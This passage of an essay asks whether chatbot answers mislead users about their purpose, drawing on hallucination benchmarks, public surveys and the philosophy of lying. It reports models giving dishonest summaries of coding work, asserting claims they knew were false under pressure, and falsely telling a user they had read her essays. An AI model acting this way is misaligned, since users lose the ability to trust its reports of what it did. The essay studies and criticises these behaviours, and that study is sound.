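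Human raters hardly agreed about what counted as misleading language. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.18 for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. The language model that did most of the judging matched the majority of raters in 70 to 90% of cases. The raters' low agreement weakens the findings about kinds of misleading language, but not the table of claims about products, which doesn't depend on judging whether language is misleading.

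Finally, none of these tests measures whether people were misled about the assistant's purpose. The researchers recorded what customers bought and how satisfied they were, but did not ask whether customers thought the assistant was trying to inform them or to please them.

### Doubt that does not reach the reader

One way researchers try to find out what a model represents as true, without asking it, is to examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They show the model many true and false statements and train a small program to distinguish the true ones from the false ones using only the activations. Kalai and colleagues cite research from 2022 onwards which found that activations contain information about whether an answer is accurate and how uncertain the model is.

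Such signals do not prove that a model has beliefs. Tree rings carry information about past droughts, but trees have no beliefs. A signal may also track what people commonly write instead of what is true, and the two are hard to separate when most of the test statements are common knowledge. To show that a model's answers are indifferent to what it represents, we need to know whether the signal affects the answers.

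*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) comes close to testing this. It describes a signal of doubt that comes from the model itself, without any list of correct answers, and uses it to train the model to decline questions when it shows doubt. In tests on six small models, the largest with eight billion parameters, this reduced false answers. The models avoided about seven wrong answers for each correct answer they gave up. Training them harder on the doubtful questions, without teaching them to decline, had no such effect. Apparently, the models already had useful information about their own reliability, but ordinary training had not taught them to act on it.

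The same gap exists in much larger models. Anthropic reported that its tests of Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, had found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model answered confidently while unsure. This is what DeVilling described, and it is the best current evidence for a form of indifference. But although the wording in these cases doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty, the answer may still be the model's best estimate of the truth.

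### Why guessing pays

Unlike DeVilling, Kalai and colleagues attribute this habit to the way language models are tested. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model gives a 30% probability to 1874 and less to every other year. Its expected score is 0.3 if it answers "1874" and 0 if it answers "I don't know". However unsure the model is, guessing never scores worse, so developers who compete for high scores will end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

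They propose that each question should state a confidence target, *t*. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points for answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.75, a mistake costs three points, so the model that is 30% sure of 1874 would expect to lose 1.8 points by answering.

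On this account, developers do train models towards truth, because only true answers score. But the scoring doesn't reward a model for distinguishing a guess from knowledge, since a lucky "1874" earns the same point as one based on good evidence. DeVilling and Kalai's group therefore attribute the same confident tone to different rewards, and both rewards could affect the same chatbot. The remedies would differ too. Raters who know more would help with DeVilling's problem, but even a perfectly informed examiner would encourage guessing if she gave no credit for blanks.

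Some developers have changed the scoring. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to an Anthropic report from April 2026, describes tests of factual knowledge that grade each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and subtract the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones. Each mistake subtracts one point, which corresponds to a target of 0.5, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

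### Honesty apart from accuracy

The MASK benchmark, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, measures a model's honesty separately from its accuracy. It first uses neutral questions to find out what the model represents as true. Then it puts the model under pressure, for example by giving it the role of a publicist, and checks whether its statements contradict those earlier answers. A model that contradicts itself counts as dishonest even if its first answer was mistaken.

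More capable models are not necessarily more honest in this sense. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew were false when it judged them fairly harmless. This is closer to lying, or to acting, than to bullshit. In ordinary use, the model's claims depended on what it represented as true, but the instructions could remove that dependence.

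Other measures have improved greatly. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for dishonest summaries in coding work, which fell from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 invented facts and flattered users much less than Sonnet 4.6. Users read these coding summaries to find out what the system has done, so a false one misleads them about the system's work as well as about the world.

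One of the most informative tests of factual knowledge is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of hard questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. Its net score, which ranges from −100 to 100, rises with correct answers, falls with wrong ones and is unaffected by refusals. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 67 and answered 79% of the questions correctly, although Artificial Analysis had meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy.

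That score is hard to reconcile with the view that a model's output has nothing to do with the facts. Most of these questions have many plausible answers, so a system that produced plausible text without regard to truth would be wrong nearly every time and score close to −100.

The leading model, Fable 5.2, still often guesses when it does not know the answer. If the net score in the same figures is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 12% of the questions wrong and left about 9% unanswered or half answered. So when it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had a similar profile. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that it ranked first for accuracy in June 2026 but fifteenth for avoiding wrong answers when it did not know. Google's Gemini 4 models do far better, giving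 wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they fail to answer correctly.

A low rate of this kind is not in itself a sign of knowledge, since a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by comparison, ranks third on that measure at 8%. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares two older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of its questions. Llama gave false answers to 30% and declined the rest, while Gemma gave false answers to 58.67% and declined almost nothing. Their knowledge was about equal, so the difference lies in how each responded when it lacked an answer. But refusing also has a drawback, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined about half of the questions.

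*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) warns that many supposed reductions in hallucination only trade useful answers for fewer errors in this way. Even a well-calibrated model may have to decline an impractical number of questions before its remaining answers are highly reliable, because calibration is an average. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 60% and was right 60% of the time would be calibrated, but it could not identify which answers to withhold. Claude Mythos 5.1 made the opposite trade. It declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had a slightly lower net score.

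Companies' own figures deserve some caution. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% on the day of the launch and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers complained to her that OpenAI had published barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions. Both sets of figures show a large improvement on the earlier model, but outsiders cannot tell from either how much of it came from knowing more and how much from declining to answer more often.

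### Search and checked answers

In these tests of factual recall, models mostly answer from memory, as the historian's chatbot did. Searching changes how an answer depends on the facts. If a chatbot finds the opening date in the railway's archive and repeats it, a different record would have led it to give a different date. Such an answer also passes Fisher's test. Search helps most with facts that appear in only one or two places, which models recall least reliably. As with any second-hand report, the page may be wrong, or the chatbot may misstate it.

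Working step by step has helped with a different sort of question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. The word was in the prompt, but V3 processed it in chunks such as "EEP" and had no good way of counting letters. The company's reasoning model, R1, spells such a word out letter by letter and reliably gets the count right. Reasoning cannot supply the opening date of a station that is absent from the model's training data, although it might help the model detect that it is guessing.

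Rewards for correct answers are the hardest change to reconcile with Hicks, Humphries and Slater's 2024 account. *ChatGPT is bullshit, my philosophical commentary*, a post on a personal blog, objects that developers now reward models directly for correct mathematics and working code, so producing a normal-seeming response is no longer a model's only goal. The objection is sound for mathematics and code, but Fable 5.2's wrong answers suggest that the care a model learns in such work carries over only partly to local history. Developers can also reward a model for declining to answer when it is unsure, and *I-CALM* (2026) surveys several methods. For dates and other plain facts, this is closer to the historian's problem than rewarding correct mathematics is.

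Kalai and colleagues argue that their analysis still applies to models that reason and search, because a search may find nothing and the usual tests then reward guessing. A chatbot of 2026 might therefore take the historian's date from the archive's own page, draw it from strong evidence in its training text, or guess it after an unsuccessful search. The charge of indifference is plausible only in the last case, and even there it applies less to the choice of year, which may be the model's best estimate, than to the unqualified statement that the station opened in 1874.

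## What people take a chatbot to be doing when it answers

The charge that chatbots mislead people about purpose depends on what their users believe. If readers know that a chatbot's flat statement that the station opened in 1874 may be a guess, it doesn't mislead them about its purpose, just as nobody in a bull session mistakes the talk for testimony. The historian believed that someone or something had checked her date, but if hardly anyone else would make that mistake, the charge is much less interesting.

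### Databases, scripts and guesses

In August 2025 two American organisations, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, polled 2,301 adults about AI and published the data. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the results, gives the answers to a question about what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a prompt:

| What the chatbot is doing | Share of respondents |
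|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

Regular users did no better than anyone else, with 44% choosing the database answer and 27% the word-guessing answer. About half the public (51%) knew what "hallucination" means in AI, and users were slightly less likely to know than non-users.

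The historian's view is therefore common. In total, 72% of respondents chose the database, the script or the hidden human. In all three cases, a person at some point wrote the answer down as an answer, which nobody has done when a model answers from memory.

These figures show less misunderstanding than they seem to. Respondents had to pick from a short list, which had no suitable option for someone who thinks that a chatbot works its answers out. "Looking things up" is also a fair description of a chatbot that searches the web before it replies, as many already did in 2025. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), which examined logs of conversations about programming, points out that one assistant may have access to an organisation's internal files but not to the internet, while another can read the files on the user's own computer. People who switch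 between such tools have to keep revising their beliefs about what each can do, because a belief that is true of one may be false of another, and the two may look much the same on the screen.

The poll also asked how chatbots work, which is only indirect evidence of what people think chatbots are meant to do. Someone who correctly says that chatbots guess words may still think that engineers have trained the guesses to be accurate, which is true for many subjects. Someone else may believe that chatbots use a database but think it is full of errors.

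People are also surer of their understanding than they should be. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of 5,154 American adults surveyed in July 2026 said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents scored 48% on average when judging whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and guessing would give about 50%. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%. If people could also answer that they did not know, some of the low scores may reflect caution, but daily users were still much more confident than everyone else and hardly more knowledgeable.

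Experience may weaken the impression that a chatbot has a mind. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites a finding by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro about how people react when ChatGPT produces nonsense. Those with a background in computer science, or who used language models heavily, took the nonsense for an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, and found this uncanny. The Searchlight figures suggest that experience does little to weaken the belief that the model has looked the answer up, although the two studies had different participants and questions.

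### Ken at the hotel desk

Philosophers who say that a chatbot cannot deceive usually argue that it has no intentions. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested whether ordinary people share this view. He recruited 399 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 333 who passed his checks. Each read a story about Ken, the receptionist at a London hotel, in which a guest asks to speak to the manager, Mary. Ken thinks she is in her office and does not want anyone to disturb her, and he tells the guest that she is not in the hotel.

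Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence" that could make its own decisions. In half the versions, Mary was in her office. In the rest, she had gone out on an errand without Ken knowing, so what he said was true by accident, like what Sartre's prisoner said about the cemetery. These are the shares of participants who answered yes to three questions. Kneer reports the percentages for lying, and we can work out the others from his regression coefficients.

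| Question | Robot, false statement | Human, false statement | Robot, true statement | Human, true statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Ken lie? | 92% | 92% | 64% | 75% |
| Did he intend to deceive the guest? | 85% | 83% | 78% | 97% |
| Did he actually deceive the guest? | 97% | 98% | 18% | 16% |

When the statement was false, people judged the robot and the human almost identically. They also blamed the two equally. The only clear difference was that, when Ken happened to be right, participants were more willing to say that the human had intended to deceive than that the robot had.

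Kneer's results have limited bearing on chatbots. His story tells participants that the robot thinks Mary is in her office and knows that she wants to be left alone. Philosophers dispute whether chatbots can think or know such things, but participants had to decide only whether a robot that did could lie. Ken is also not indifferent to the truth, because he has a view about where Mary is and says the opposite. If he were bullshitting, he would have no idea where she was and would say whatever got rid of the guest. A result in a footnote is a little closer to that case. In the false versions, roughly 10% more participants said that Ken had lied than said he had intended to deceive. A reviewer suggested that some of them saw an "indifferent lie", in which the speaker does not care whether the hearer ends up deceived.

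People may call the robot a liar only loosely, as they might say that a laptop is "thinking". Kneer cites evidence against this from his work with Michael Stuart, in which most participants declined the option of saying that an AI had "knowledge" in scare quotes instead of knowledge. Other findings he cites point the other way. In one study, people reasoned about robots much as they reason about humans, yet would not say outright that robots have minds. In another, people who accepted that an AI's painting was art would not say that the AI had wanted to make a painting. What people attribute to machines seems to depend a good deal on the situation they are asked to imagine.

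Such judgments are good evidence about what the word "lie" means, since its meaning depends on how competent speakers use it. A philosopher who thinks "the robot lied" is a confusion, like "the number seven is asleep", has to explain why competent speakers say it. But the judgments are poor evidence about whether any particular chatbot lies. People who know what "gold" means can still be wrong about whether a ring is made of it. Kneer does not claim otherwise. He is interested in how people treat machines, which depends on what they believe about them, and he warns that someone who blames the robot may blame the people behind it less than they deserve. He and Stuart found this in other experiments.

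The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to the historian's case. When Ken's statement was true, fewer than one participant in five thought he had deceived the guest, although the guest presumably now thinks Ken was being honest with him. If people generally judge this way, they would not say that a chatbot that guessed the right year had deceived the historian. But the story is about where Mary is, so participants probably took the question to be whether Ken had deceived the guest about that.

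People do recognise deception about a speaker or source when researchers put it in front of them. HERA's *NIHAI*, a page about a European research project that Kneer leads, summarises experiments by Kürthy and Kneer on the concept of fake news. Participants were more likely to classify a story as fake news if it was false, and also if there was deception about its source, which could make a difference even when the content was true. (The project's studies comparing what people expect of a chatbot's assertions with what they expect of a human's, which would bear directly on the historian's case, were still under way.)

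Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested Danaher's three kinds of robot deception on 498 people, each of whom read one story:

- A care robot tells Maria, who has Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon. It has the information that he died three years ago.
- A robot housekeeper in a holiday rental secretly records video of the guest.
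- A robot in a furniture shop helps a colleague, Anita, to carry a couch and remarks, "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow". It has no feelings. Anita, concerned, tells it to stop working.

Participants rated the secret recording as the most deceptive and often held someone other than the robot responsible for it. They found the robot that feigned soreness about as deceptive as the one that told Maria a falsehood, but generally approved of the falsehood and disapproved of the feigned soreness. One story for each type of deception is not much to generalise from, and the falsehood told to Maria was a kind one. Still, participants were willing to call a machine's behaviour deceptive when the machine misrepresented itself.

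### The apology and the story

The sore robot says something false, since it will not be sore tomorrow. A chatbot's apology can come closer to misleading about purpose alone. Suppose the chatbot had first told the historian that her station opened in 1881. She objects, and it correctly replies that the station opened in 1874 and that its previous answer gave the wrong year. It then adds, "I apologise for the mistake." J. L. Austin called utterances like "I apologise" performative, because a person who says them in the right circumstances is doing something, in this case apologising, rather than making a report that could be true or false. So if the reply misleads the historian, it does so by making her think someone has apologised when nobody has.

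Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that a chatbot cannot apologise. Their linguistic argument is that an apology expresses an attitude towards something that *I* did, and a model does not acquire such attitudes by learning from text in which other people write "I". Someone who hears a stranger say "I am angry" attributes the anger to the stranger, not to himself. Their moral argument is that to accept an apology is to treat the other party as accountable and able to commit itself to doing better. Many chatbots keep nothing from a conversation once the user closes the window, and an improvement in a later answer does not show that the apology expressed a change of heart.

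Chatbots also apologise whether or not they have done anything wrong. In October 2024 someone opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that one of its earlier answers had been wrong and had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that his trust was important to it and that it wanted to help make things right. It also asked what the topic had been, so it was apologising for an answer it could not identify. This is a less pure example than the historian's, because "Your trust is important to me" is a claim about Copilot, and a false one if Copilot cares about nothing.

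Magnus and colleagues recognise that Frankfurt's account does not quite fit these cases. An apology can be sincere or insincere, but it can't be accurate or inaccurate, so it makes little sense to complain that the speaker did not care whether it was true. Cohen's approach of judging the text by itself does not help either, since a person could use the same sentences to make a perfectly good apology. Magnus and colleagues consider widening "bullshit" to cover indifference to whether the act succeeds, or to the moral record of who did what to whom, and they leave the choice of word open. They don't describe the problem in terms of purpose, but that description already fits without being widened, because the text is worded as a proper apology but isn't one.

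Mallory holds that we only pretend that chatbots speak. Magnus and colleagues accept this view for assertions, for the sake of argument, but argue that it does not help with apologies. The historian can learn a fact about a station by pretending that a chatbot has told her something, but pretending that it has apologised leads only to more make-believe about its regrets. They allow that this could change. If a chatbot apologised more profusely for graver mistakes, and did not apologise when it had made none, its apologies would carry information that a user could act on without believing that anybody was sorry.

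It is harder to say whether an apology of this kind actually misleads many people. A bank's recorded message apologises for the delay to everyone on hold, and no caller thinks the recording feels remorse. Magnus and colleagues think that a chatbot's apology is at most a "rote apology" of the same sort, and users who already hear it that way are not mistaken. One could object that, unlike a recording's, a chatbot's wording fits the occasion, and that research suggests users prefer apologies with explanations and expressions of empathy. But users can prefer these apologies without believing they are sincere, just as callers prefer a courteous recording to a curt one. A better reason for concern is that the chatbot's "I" directs the historian's complaint to something that can't make amends, when there is a company that could. The "we" in the bank's message refers to the bank, which can hire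 more staff.

Another example from the same paper contains both a story and an apology. A user asked Google's Gemini for a story about a surgeon, and it produced one about a "tall, lean man". The text would be worthless as a report because no such man exists, but the user had asked for fiction and knew he was getting it. All of the content is invented, but nothing about its purpose is misrepresented. The historian was in the opposite situation, since she received a true sentence but was wrong about what it was.

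The user then asked why Gemini had assumed that the surgeon was a man. The reply described this as "a subconscious bias on my part" and apologised for perpetuating a stereotype. The user had not asked for a fictional confession, and the reply appeared to be a candid account of how the story came about, although nothing marked the shift from fiction. There is little reason to think that Gemini had any insight into the cause, so the reply's claim about it may also mislead about content.

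A
character in a computer game can apologise for stealing a player's sword without this problem, because the theft and the regret belong to the same fiction. Some users of companion chatbots may be treating the conversation as fiction too. But the company behind one of them, Replika, advertises it as "the AI companion who cares", which invites people to take the caring as real.

A shared purpose may also cover only part of a text. Suppose the historian asks for a short story set in her town, and the story includes a passing reference to the railway's arrival in 1874. She knows the heroine is invented, but she may assume the date is real, because novelists often look such things up.

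### Knowing that chatbots make mistakes

Most people who use chatbots know that chatbots make mistakes. In the survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% said they had seen inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, though a third of those said it had happened only rarely. The same people rated the answers they had seen as moderately believable and moderately accurate. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how much they trusted AI to provide accurate information, 10% said a great deal, 37% a fair amount, 26% not much and 19% not at all. Trust also varies with the subject. In an older poll by the health-policy organisation KFF, about half the public trusted chatbots on practical matters such as cooking, but most people, including most users, were not confident that health information from chatbots was accurate.

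Many people act on what chatbots tell them, though the public is hardly credulous. According to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the week before the poll. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 users in the United States and Britain, found that 35.5% rarely or never check answers that sound confident, though F-Secure sells security software and has an interest in worrying people. Not checking can be sensible, for example when the question is how long to boil an egg. Checking may also be difficult, since only 20% of the adults in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) thought it easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate.

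A person can know that chatbots err and still, without confusion, take each answer as a sincere report. A historian may likewise believe every sentence in her long book and also believe that, like all long books, it contains a mistake somewhere. Newspaper readers have a similar attitude. A chatbot user who thinks this way has allowed for mistakes but not for unmarked guesses. Surveys of trust don't show how many users think this way, because someone who trusts chatbots "not much" may think that they try to get things right and fail, or that they don't try. It would be more useful to ask people whether they expect a chatbot to tell them when it doesn't know.

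Other users may understand in general what a chatbot is doing but forget it when they read a particular answer. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* uses the term "partial deception" for what happens when people understand that they are dealing with a machine but still respond to it emotionally and socially as if it were a subject. Unlike the suspension of disbelief in a theatre, this response can be involuntary. Magnus and colleagues make a similar point about apologies. What users would say on reflection does not determine how the words strike them during a conversation. Something similar could happen with facts. The historian might tick "guessing what words should come next" on a questionnaire and later copy down a date as though somebody had told it to her. If so, polls like Searchlight's, which record what people think when asked, could underestimate how often users mistake the purpose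 of an answer.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes experiments in which people received different messages about language models. In two separate samples, messages that presented the models as companions made people more inclined to attribute mental capacities to them. The messages seemed to have little effect overall on how much people relied on the models for facts, though presenting the models as machines may have made people rely less on inconsistent answers. So a notice may correct a user's idea of what a chatbot is without much changing how she treats its answers.

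*Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, based on a survey of 220 ChatGPT users and interviews with 12, found that users grew more cautious after they met false information, but more trusting again as they came to see the tool's advantages. The problems they reported most often were oversimplified and outdated answers. Users learn from such problems only if they notice them. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that one in nine Britons who use AI every day to find facts say they have never encountered a hallucination. Some may have been lucky or careful, and others may have missed the errors.

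In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?*, only 10% of people thought that chatbots gave them, to a very great extent, the information they needed to judge whether a response was trustworthy. A general warning such as "This chatbot can make mistakes" doesn't provide that information, because it applies equally to an answer about the capital of France and one about the opening of the station.

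## How a mistake about purpose becomes a mistake about facts

The historian mistakenly believes that someone or something checked her date, which has done her no harm so far. Whether the belief stays harmless or leads her to record many wrong dates depends mostly on what she asks the chatbot next.

### Four outcomes of one question

In each case below, the historian asks when her station opened and believes that the chatbot looked the answer up.

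| | She is right about the purpose | She is wrong about the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **She is right about the facts** | The chatbot finds 1874 on the archive's website and repeats it. | The chatbot guesses 1874, which happens to be correct. |
| **She is wrong about the facts** | The chatbot finds a misprint, 1847, on the archive's website and repeats it. | The chatbot guesses 1881. |

A misprint is ordinary bad luck, a risk that people who rely on libraries have always run. If she learns of it, she can correct that one date and go on trusting the chatbot's other answers about as much as before. But if she learns that 1881 was a guess, she has to recheck every date the chatbot ever gave her, including the correct ones, because she accepted them all for the same false reason. When the chatbot guesses 1874 and happens to be right, she still relies on that false reason and has no sign that anything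 is wrong.

### A listener who trusts too much

The numbers in this example are an illustration and do not come from any study. A listener puts a long series of yes-or-no questions to a speaker. Each question is equally likely to go either way, and she knows nothing about the subject. She believes that he checks his answers and is right 90% of the time, so she gives each answer a credence of 0.9. (A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1.) We can measure her error by squaring the difference between her credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer costs her (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and a wrong one costs her 0.9² = 0.81. If the speaker is right with frequency *r*, her mean squared error is

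0.01*r* + 0.81(1 − *r*).

If she ignored him and gave both answers a credence of 0.5, her error would always be 0.25.

| How the speaker answers | How often he is right | Her mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of the truth, as if by tossing a coin | 50% | 0.41 |
| Without caring about the truth, but usually correctly | 90% | 0.09 |
| In the same uncaring way, on harder questions | 30% | 0.57 |

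Suppose a listener believes that a speaker has checked everything he tells her. If he actually decides what to say by tossing a coin, she would have done better to ignore him. If he doesn't care about the truth but is right 90% of the time anyway, her beliefs about the facts are just as accurate as they would have been if he had checked.

A speaker who does not care about the truth might still be right so often because he gives the popular answer, which is correct for most questions. An article in Communications of the ACM suggests reading chatbots in roughly this way. It points out that a chatbot's response shows what many people say on a topic, and that how useful this is depends on how coherent and diverse those people are.

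Now suppose the questions change to ones that most people get wrong, such as whether goldfish forget everything within a few seconds. The speaker still gives the popular answer, so he is right only 30% of the time. The listener continues to give his answers a credence of 0.9, so her error rises to 0.57, more than twice what it would be if she ignored him.

We can divide her error into two parts:

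error = *r*(1 − *r*) + (0.9 − *r*)².

The first part would remain even if she knew exactly how reliable he was. The second comes from misjudging his reliability. On the harder questions the two parts are 0.21 and 0.36, so the second accounts for most of her error. A listener who knew that he gave popular answers, and recognised these as questions people often get wrong, could give each answer a credence of 0.3. Her error would then be 0.21, slightly lower than if she ignored him.

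### Why a good record does not protect her

A listener uses her belief about a speaker's purpose to predict when he will fail. A speaker who looks things up will fail where the records are missing or wrong, while one who repeats popular opinion will fail where popular opinion is wrong. If both are right 90% of the time on ordinary questions, she can't find out which one she is dealing with by asking more ordinary questions.

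The historian could easily make this mistake. She might test the chatbot on the opening dates of a few famous London stations, find that it gets them all right, and then ask about twenty halts on rural branch lines. The change might matter little if the chatbot were looking the dates up, since a good railway gazetteer lists small stations as well as large ones. But a chatbot answering from memory is much less reliable on the halts, because its training text may have mentioned each one only once or not at all.

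An honest speaker may do just as badly. If he shares the popular misconceptions, he too will be right only 30% of the time, and the listener's error will be 0.57 even though she was right that he was trying. A mistake about purpose is therefore only one way to produce this error. But a speaker who is trying to get things right has a reason to notice when a question is outside his knowledge and to say so. If he answered "I don't know" to each of the harder questions, the listener would fall back on 0.5, and her error would be 0.25. When she thinks a speaker is trying and he expresses no doubts, she takes that as a sign that he has none.

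*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) similarly notes that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a particular case. It therefore calls for more than accuracy from AI systems in high-stakes work, including responsiveness to the needs of the people who depend on them.

The damage can also be hard to see in an average. If only one question in ten is of the harder kind, the speaker is still right 84% of the time, and the listener's overall error rises only from 0.09 to about 0.14. She may well notice nothing, even though the harder questions now account for about two-fifths of her error.

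Unwarranted suspicion also makes a reader less accurate. A reader who has heard that chatbots only guess might give every answer a credence of 0.5. If the chatbot is in fact looking things up and is right 90% of the time, her average squared error is 0.25, when a credence of 0.9 would have made it 0.09. Mistaking reports for guesses therefore adds 0.16 to her error, the same amount that the trusting listener adds by mistaking coin tosses for reports.

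### Whether a true answer can wrong anyone

Suppose the historian asks one question, gets the right year by luck, prints it and never learns how the chatbot produced it. In that case, it is much less obvious that anyone has wronged her.

Moral philosophers have a related dispute about whether lying is worse than misleading people with the truth. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, gives the example of a woman who wants people to think she grew up an orphan. She tells them that when she was two, her parents went to the top of their high-rise and jumped. They did jump, but on a trampoline they kept on the roof. If she had said that they jumped off the building, she would have lied. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that, other things being equal, misleading people this way is no better than lying to them. As Barber reconstructs Saul's argument, a moral difference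 would have to come from the outcome, the motive or the method. The outcome and motive are the same in both cases, and suggesting a falsehood is morally no better than stating one. Webber (2023) notes that Clea Rees goes further and argues that misleading is generally worse than lying.

It would be wrong for a company to print "We have checked this date" beneath a guess. If Saul is right, deliberately designing the answer to give the same impression would be no better. But Saul's argument does not show that misleading about purpose is as bad as misleading about content, because a historian misled only about purpose may still get the right year from a lucky guess, while one misled about content ends up with the wrong year. If the lucky guess wrongs her, it must do so for some reason other than giving her a false belief about the station.

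In *Truthfulness without Truth*, Hazlett argues that lying is bad because a lie is a kind of false promise, not because false beliefs are bad. He imagines Karen, a nervous tennis player who will play embarrassingly badly unless she believes, falsely, that she and her opponent are evenly matched. The false belief is good for her, and a friend who tells her they are evenly matched may be doing the right thing. But the friend would rather have given her confidence without lying, which suggests that the lie was still bad in some respect. When we tell people that something is so, we often give them our word, and it is bad to give our word falsely even if what we promise is worthless. Promising someone a saucer of mud with no intention of delivering it is still a false promise. Hazlett supports this with Kant's objection to using people merely as a means. He also cites Bernard Williams, who held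 that deceiving people violates their trust and exercises power over them.

As it stands, this account does not cover a lucky guess. For Hazlett, a false promise is one that the speaker intends not to keep, and someone who guesses 1874 does not intend the year to be wrong. He is more like a man who says he will come to a party, gives it no further thought, and turns up only because his bus breaks down outside. The host has lost nothing, but she could fairly complain that he gave his word without meaning it. If we extend the account to promises that the speaker does not care about keeping, it covers both the guesser and Frankfurt's bullshitter.

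The extended account still requires someone to make a promise. A chatbot without intentions promises nothing, so the promise would have to come from the company. Hazlett allows that people can promise by implication. If a friend says she needs to know whether you are going to a formal party, and you reply that you have just bought a new tuxedo, you have implicitly promised to go. If she asks whether Smith has a girlfriend, and you say that he has been visiting New York a lot, you have only speculated. A company that sells a "research assistant", knowing that customers will rely on its dates, seems closer to the first case, though a company that states beside the answer that it is unchecked has promised very little.

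Another explanation concerns the practice that deceivers exploit. Barber imagines that he wants your bicycle, which you rarely use. It matters whether he asks for it or takes it in the night, even if he gets it either way and you would never think it was stolen. Seana Shiffrin, whose defence of the traditional view Barber discusses, holds that lying similarly abuses the channels of communication on which people depend as moral agents. On this view, a company that encourages the historian to rely on guesses takes her trust on terms she did not agree to. This is true even if the date she is given happens to be correct, just as a thief who returns the bicycle undamaged has still taken it without asking.

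Barber's proposal does not quite cover this case. He thinks the important category is "communicative dishonesty", which means expressing, by statement or insinuation, something one knows to be untrue. This excludes some deception. A man who scatters his neighbour's rubbish over the lawn to make him believe there are foxes about deceives him but expresses nothing, because he does not intend the neighbour to recognise what he is doing. The expert manner of a guess may be more like the scattered rubbish than like an insinuation, since readers infer from it that someone has checked. The guesser also does not know that 1874 is untrue. So a lucky guess is not dishonest in Barber's sense, though it relies on the same practice. But when ChatGPT falsely assured Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading her essays, its words would have been dishonest coming from a person who knew they were false.

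The historian may also have nobody who can answer for the date. If the town's archivist had told her 1874, she could have asked him how he knew, and he would have owed her an explanation. She thinks someone has vouched for the date in that way, and she may be wrong. If the date is right, she never needs the explanation, but she may still have been cheated, just as someone who sells worthless fire insurance cheats his customers even in a year when none of their houses burns down.

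### What a listener needs from a source

The opposing argument is that someone who wants to know about a railway station needs a reliable source, and that nothing else about the source matters to them. Some work in the philosophy of testimony, which studies how we learn from what others tell us, supports this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a creationist teacher, Stella, who does not believe in human evolution but teaches it correctly from the textbooks. According to Jennifer Lackey, who devised the example, Stella's pupils come to know that humans evolved.

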